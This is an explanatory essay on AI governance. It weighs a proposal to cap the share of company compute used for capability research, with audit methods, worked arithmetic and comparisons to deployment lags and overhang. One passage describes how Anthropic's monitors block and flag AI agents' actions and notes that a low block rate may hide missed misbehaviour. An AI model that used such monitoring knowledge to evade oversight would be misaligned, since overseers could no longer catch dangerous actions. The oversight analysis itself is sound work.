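A limit on pretraining loss would still let companies improve their models through post-training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. On 17 November 2026, Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project proposed limiting time on the company's chips, which both pretraining and post-training need.

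Dean and Larsen want AI companies to regularly publish how they divide their computing power and to let an independent auditor check the figures. Companies would then move computing power away from capability research, the work that makes models more capable. The table shows Dean and Larsen's example of a company before and after the change.

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
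| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Filters that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows make up the capability share, which falls from 66% to 20%. Some customer use counts towards it because a company can train its next model on its current model's output for customers. Of the 46 percentage points freed, 32 go to serving customers, so the company could sell much more AI while improving it more slowly. This should make the plan cheaper for companies than a pause that leaves their chips idle.

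Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (a burst of very rapid progress once AI systems do most AI research) by a year. They think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to set up something more durable, such as Plan A or MIRI's treaty. They published quickly because they consider the situation urgent, and say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

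### From chip records to a published share

The company would start by *logging every workload*, meaning every job that runs on its chips. Each entry would give the type of chip, the hours used and who started the job. For a research job, the log would also hold the code and data, and links to any other jobs or AI agents that the job launched. One agent can start dozens of jobs, and an auditor would need these links to trace them back to their purpose. For a job that answers customers, the log would show which model ran, how much text it processed and whether the company later trained on the result. It would also include the conversation itself, unless the company has agreed with the customer not to keep it.

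Next, AI systems and staff would sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. The company would convert hours on different chips into a single unit, such as hours on an H100, add them up, and estimate how much of its hardware was idle.

It would then *publish the shares*, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, conversion rates, estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. The report would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that the company had classified as something other than capability research. Larger projects would be more likely to be sampled.

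Finally, an outside auditor would *verify the report*. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish it where false statements have consequences. They suggest starting with the safety framework that SB 53 already requires, then moving to financial filings or a dedicated law. Liability for a false figure would give a chief executive a strong reason to find out what the company's researchers are doing.

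### A worked example

Suppose a small company has three types of chip. For its work, a new chip does as much per hour as 2.5 H100s, and an old one does as much as 0.3. These are its accounts for two weeks:

| Workload | Chip | Chip-hours | H100-equivalent hours | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the next model | New | 16,000 | 40,000 | Capability research |
| Answering customers | H100 | 30,000 | 30,000 | Customers |
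| Teaching a model to check its own reasoning | H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Doubtful |
| Studying how a model represents facts | Old | 20,000 | 6,000 | Safety research |
| Screening requests for misuse | Old | 20,000 | 6,000 | Safeguards |
| None (idle) | H100 | 8,000 | 8,000 | Idle |
| **Total** | | **104,000** | **100,000** | |

Without converting chips to H100 equivalents, training the next model would seem to take only 15% of the company's compute, but the true figure is 40% because the company trains on its best chips. If it claimed that a new chip was worth only two H100s, the figure would fall to 35% even though the chips did the same work. Engineers can honestly disagree about the conversion rate, since a new chip may be 2.5 times as fast at training but have a smaller advantage at answering customers.

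The classification of the doubtful job has a similar effect. Training a model to check its own reasoning reduces dangerous mistakes, but also makes it better at mathematics and programming. The company's capability share is 40% if it counts this work as safety research, but 50% if the auditor reclassifies it as capability research. Under a 45% cap, that decision would determine whether the company complies.

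### Where safety research ends

Much safety research has this problem. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make AI systems follow people's intentions, and companies now use it to make chatbots more useful. Research into why a model deceives its users may also reveal why it makes ordinary errors. Researchers may not know at the start which result they will get.

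Dean and Larsen count any compute that improves capabilities as capability research, even if the same work also improves safety. The doubtful job in the worked example would therefore count as capability research. Their central cases include experiments to improve algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, training more capable models, and running AI agents that help with any of these.

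The proposal acknowledges that it cannot crisply define which work counts as improving AI, and that there are many edge cases. It argues that the exact boundary matters little as long as nobody can use the permitted compute to improve capabilities by a large amount. This is a sensible test for an auditor, who can tolerate a small error in classifying a minor project but not a new training method labelled as safety research.

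A broad definition could hold back some safety research. Under a 20% cap, a safety team whose work also improved capabilities would have to compete for chips with the team training the next model, and would probably often lose. Companies might respond by choosing safety projects that improve capabilities less, which would be good, or by dropping useful ones. A separate minimum for safety research, including work with some capability benefits, could protect those projects, but it would reopen arguments over which work counts as safety research.

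AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an earlier set of options from August 2026, starts by suggesting a temporary pause on improving frontier models. A government could enforce the pause with a much simpler rule that companies must spend all their compute on inference. Auditors would have far fewer research projects to classify because any training would break the rule. But safety researchers would also be unable to train models for their experiments.

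### Auditing when companies have a reason to cheat

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method is strong enough to verify a slowdown. Companies have little reason to misreport their compute when the figures are only for information, but a cap would give them a strong incentive to understate how much they use for capability research. Dean and Larsen estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even with that incentive.

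Their summary of this estimate does not specify what the 6% is a percentage of. It probably means six percentage points of total compute, since the rest of the disclosure consists of shares of that total. A company that reported 20% might then be using 26%, which is 30% more capability compute than it reported. If they mean 6% of the reported figure, the true share would be at most 21.2%. A regulator would need to settle this before choosing a cap, because a six-point error matters much more under a cap of 15% than under one of 50%.

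In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) says an auditor has two separate jobs: confirming that the chips the auditor can see are doing what the company claims, and making sure the company isn't using any others.

The second job extends well beyond the company's own data centres. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) distinguishes the compute that developers use from the compute they own, because some rent most of theirs. An auditor would therefore also need cloud providers' records. Epoch AI also estimated that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. A partner or supplier could use some of the remaining compute for research and pass the results to the company. Auditors could look for this in contracts, payments and the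 origin of new code, but it would be harder to find than a false entry in the company's own log.

The other broad risk is mislabelled research. If every team describes its borderline projects in the most favourable way, the published share can be badly wrong even though nobody has told an outright lie. The random sample helps detect this. If a tenth of the compute outside capability research were mislabelled and spread across many projects, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time. If only 2% were mislabelled, the chance would be about 45%, but repeated samples would raise it. The auditor would still have to recognise the project from its description.

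*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that checking only aggregate figures, such as the share of compute used for training, is not enough to guard against covert AI development, and calls for evidence about individual workloads. Dean and Larsen's logs would provide such evidence if the company could not easily alter them. The paper assumes that the two sides are hostile states with advanced technology. An auditor with legal authority who works openly inside a company has an easier task.

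### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic had already published some of its own measurements in September. It said it included compute because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). The company also measured how much AI research its Claude models do and how well it oversees its AI agents.

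EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that in the week of 13–20 July, safety work took about 6% of research compute and AI-driven research about 12%. Neither is a share of all the company's compute, so readers cannot compare them directly with the 66% and 20% in Dean and Larsen's example. As a share of research compute, research outside capabilities in that example also takes about 6% (4 of 68 percentage points). After the reallocation, it takes 37% (11 of 30).

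IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), in Chinese, gives the fullest account of the other two measurements. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 research tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from high-level instructions while people supervise. AI was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, but none of the work was fully autonomous.

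To oversee its agents, Anthropic analysed more than a billion of their decisions in August. A monitor that checks actions before they happen blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reviews completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and human reviewers read the 50 with the highest priority.

| Measurement | What it tells the public | What an auditor would still need |
|---|---|---|
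| Compute allocation | How Anthropic divided its research compute in one week | Logs covering many weeks, and a count of all the chips Anthropic uses, including rented ones |
| AI-led research | How quickly Claude is taking over research tasks | The task records, and human ratings of a sample to compare with Claude's |
| Oversight of agents | How often the monitors intervene | Tests showing how many dangerous actions the monitors miss |

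One week's figures may be unrepresentative, since a large training run can start or finish at any time. The oversight figures are the hardest to interpret, because a low blocking rate could mean either that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses most of what they do wrong. An auditor could tell which is true by having testers plant harmful actions and counting how many the monitor catches.

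Anthropic plans to let its embedded evaluators monitor these measurements. Redaction could be less of a problem here than it was when METR assessed Anthropic's acceleration, because a rival learns little from knowing that a company spent 64% of its compute on capability research. The auditor would have to keep the underlying logs secret, but could publish the totals and state whether they were accurate.

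### How much a smaller share would slow research

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model that gives a rough idea of the effect. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and chips are useless for research unless somebody has ideas to test. The model combines the two as follows:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

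If labour stays the same and the share of compute falls from 66% to 20%, progress slows to (20/66)^0.45, or about 58% of its previous speed. With a 15% cap, it slows to about 51%. The slowdown would be greater if AI agents did much of the labour, because they run on the same chips and count towards the cap. If labour fell as much as compute under the 20% cap, progress would slow to 30% of its previous speed.

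This model also changes how to interpret METR's finding that AI itself probably caused about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. Tadepalli argues that faster researchers would have given Anthropic a strong incentive to buy more chips for their experiments. Allowing for those chips reduces the share due to AI to less than half. If that is right, compute is a larger part of the cause, and restricting it would work better than METR's figure implies.

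In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 improvements to pretraining and concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow innovation dramatically. Many of the improvements had needed few chips. But among those that used a lot of compute, the amount needed doubled each year, so a cap may affect future research more than the research in the study. Companies would also drop their least promising experiments first, which would reduce the slowdown.

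Another weakness of capping a share is that the amount of compute it allows grows with the company's total. If a company doubles its compute every six months, then after about ten months 20% of the total will be as much compute as the original 66%. That would still be less than a third of the research compute the company would have had without a cap. To prevent this growth, a regulator could lower the percentage over time or cap the number of chip-hours instead.

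Where the freed compute goes also matters. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks whether extra compute for safety research should come from customers or from capability research. In the main version of the model, taking it from customers early on reduces the probability of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. The best rule tested that also cut capability research lowered the probability by at most one more percentage point.

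Gan's result seems to count against a plan that gives most of the freed compute to customers. But the regulator in Gan's model has to meet a deadline for every new level of capability, which rules out much of the delay that Dean and Larsen want. The result also depends on safety researchers making good use of many more chips. Anthropic has noted that safety research often needs much less compute than frontier training, so the benefit might run out sooner than in the model. Sending more of the freed compute to safety research and less to customers would still be reasonable, at least until safety teams had all the chips they could use.

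### Delaying new models and limiting new methods

A government could instead restrict which models a company uses for AI research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (Lifland and Dean, posting as elifland and romeo, 2026) defines a deployment lag as a rule that AI research may use only models of at least a certain age, or models no more capable than those. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is a very short lag. A freeze bars companies from using any model above a fixed level of capability for this research.

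They judge that compute caps are about as good as lags and freezes, or slightly better. A cap slows research immediately, while a lag has more effect later, when AI does most of the research and each new model would greatly speed up work on the next. Politics aside, they would combine a cap with a lag, but they think the choice is close enough that campaigners should support whichever policy proves much easier to pass. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger had argued for blocking internal deployment rather than reallocating compute, mainly within a system based on risk assessments.

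Lifland thinks a lag would also require compute accounts. An auditor would have to confirm that no internal job was running a restricted model, and that the company wasn't getting the same help through a model it had sold to a customer or from another company's model. This would require a record of what all the chips are doing, much like the one needed for a cap.

SB 27, the California bill from December, would impose both a cap and a lag from April 2027, but it leaves the cap's percentage and the lag's length blank. Lifland and colleagues support it and think that, optimistically, it could gain about a year. Their main technical concern is that it exempts models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Companies could switch to these smaller models, because algorithms have probably improved so quickly that a new one could do better research than the older, larger models that a lag of several months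 would allow.

The bill also lets each developer choose how to count its operations, so a company could pick the method that makes its capability share look smallest. Independent verification of the compute reports would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and until then the regulator could not audit them itself. This gap is serious because Dean and Larsen have doubts about their own basic method.

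Regulators could also try to limit algorithmic progress directly. Larsen and colleagues have published a version of Pachocki's proposal that would restrict both large pretraining runs and progress in pretraining methods. Such a limit needs a measure of progress. Davidson explains that some methods help large runs far more than small ones, so a company could honestly report a small gain from a discovery that later proved important.

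A cap on research compute avoids some of this difficulty because it slows the search for new methods without requiring anyone to measure each discovery or decide which ideas to ban, as the MIRI treaty would. Its effect is less certain, though, because it does not stop researchers from testing a good idea that needs only a few chips.

### What builds up under each limit

Almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang, as Larsen and colleagues acknowledge, but the unused capacity takes different forms.

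| What the limit restricts | What builds up | Who could use it | What a sudden end would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Better pretraining methods, not yet used in a large run | Any developer that learns the methods | A much stronger pretrained model in the next large run |
| Share of compute for capability research | Chips that are serving customers | Whoever controls the chips | 3.3 times as much research compute, if the share returns from 20% to 66% |
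| Algorithmic progress | Chips, and ideas that nobody has tested | Mostly the owners of the chips | Larger runs with existing methods, then faster research |
| Use of new models for research | Models that are waiting out the lag | The developer, or anyone who steals the weights | Research by more capable AI |

The loss limit creates somewhat less overhang than a limit on all capabilities would, because companies can use new post-training methods as they find them. Unused pretraining methods can still leak, which Lifland considers a strong reason to slow research as well as training runs. Chips are much harder to steal than methods, but a company can switch them from serving customers to research very quickly.

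Whether an overhang makes a limit worse than no limit depends on how the later speed-up compares with the delay. Suppose a limit halves a company's rate of progress for a year, leaving it six months behind its old schedule. If the limit then ends suddenly, and the accumulated chips and methods let the company progress at twice the old rate, it returns to its original schedule after another six months.

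If a dangerous capability would have arrived in month 15 without the limit, it now arrives in month 16.5, a delay of only six weeks. But the last nine months' worth of progress now happens in four and a half months, so researchers have half as much time to study each new model and governments have half as much time to react. If the capability was originally due in month 24, the limit doesn't delay it at all.

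That could well be a bad trade if researchers learn most from the last models before the danger point, but it could be a good one if they can do a lot with the first year, such as improving security or building the inspection system for a longer agreement. Larsen and colleagues point out that the jump may never happen, since governments could keep the limits in place or lift them gradually. For instance, raising the capability share by about a tenth each month would return it from 20% to 66% over a year.

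The overhang may also be smaller than such calculations suggest. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* lists ways in which AI progress leads to more progress by bringing in revenue, investment and talented staff. If progress slowed, companies might therefore buy fewer chips and hire fewer researchers during the limit. This argument is weaker for compute reallocation than for the other three limits, because a company that moves a third of its chips to paying customers might earn more and buy even more chips. A cap on the share would then need to last longer, or be lifted more gradually, to avoid a large jump at the end.
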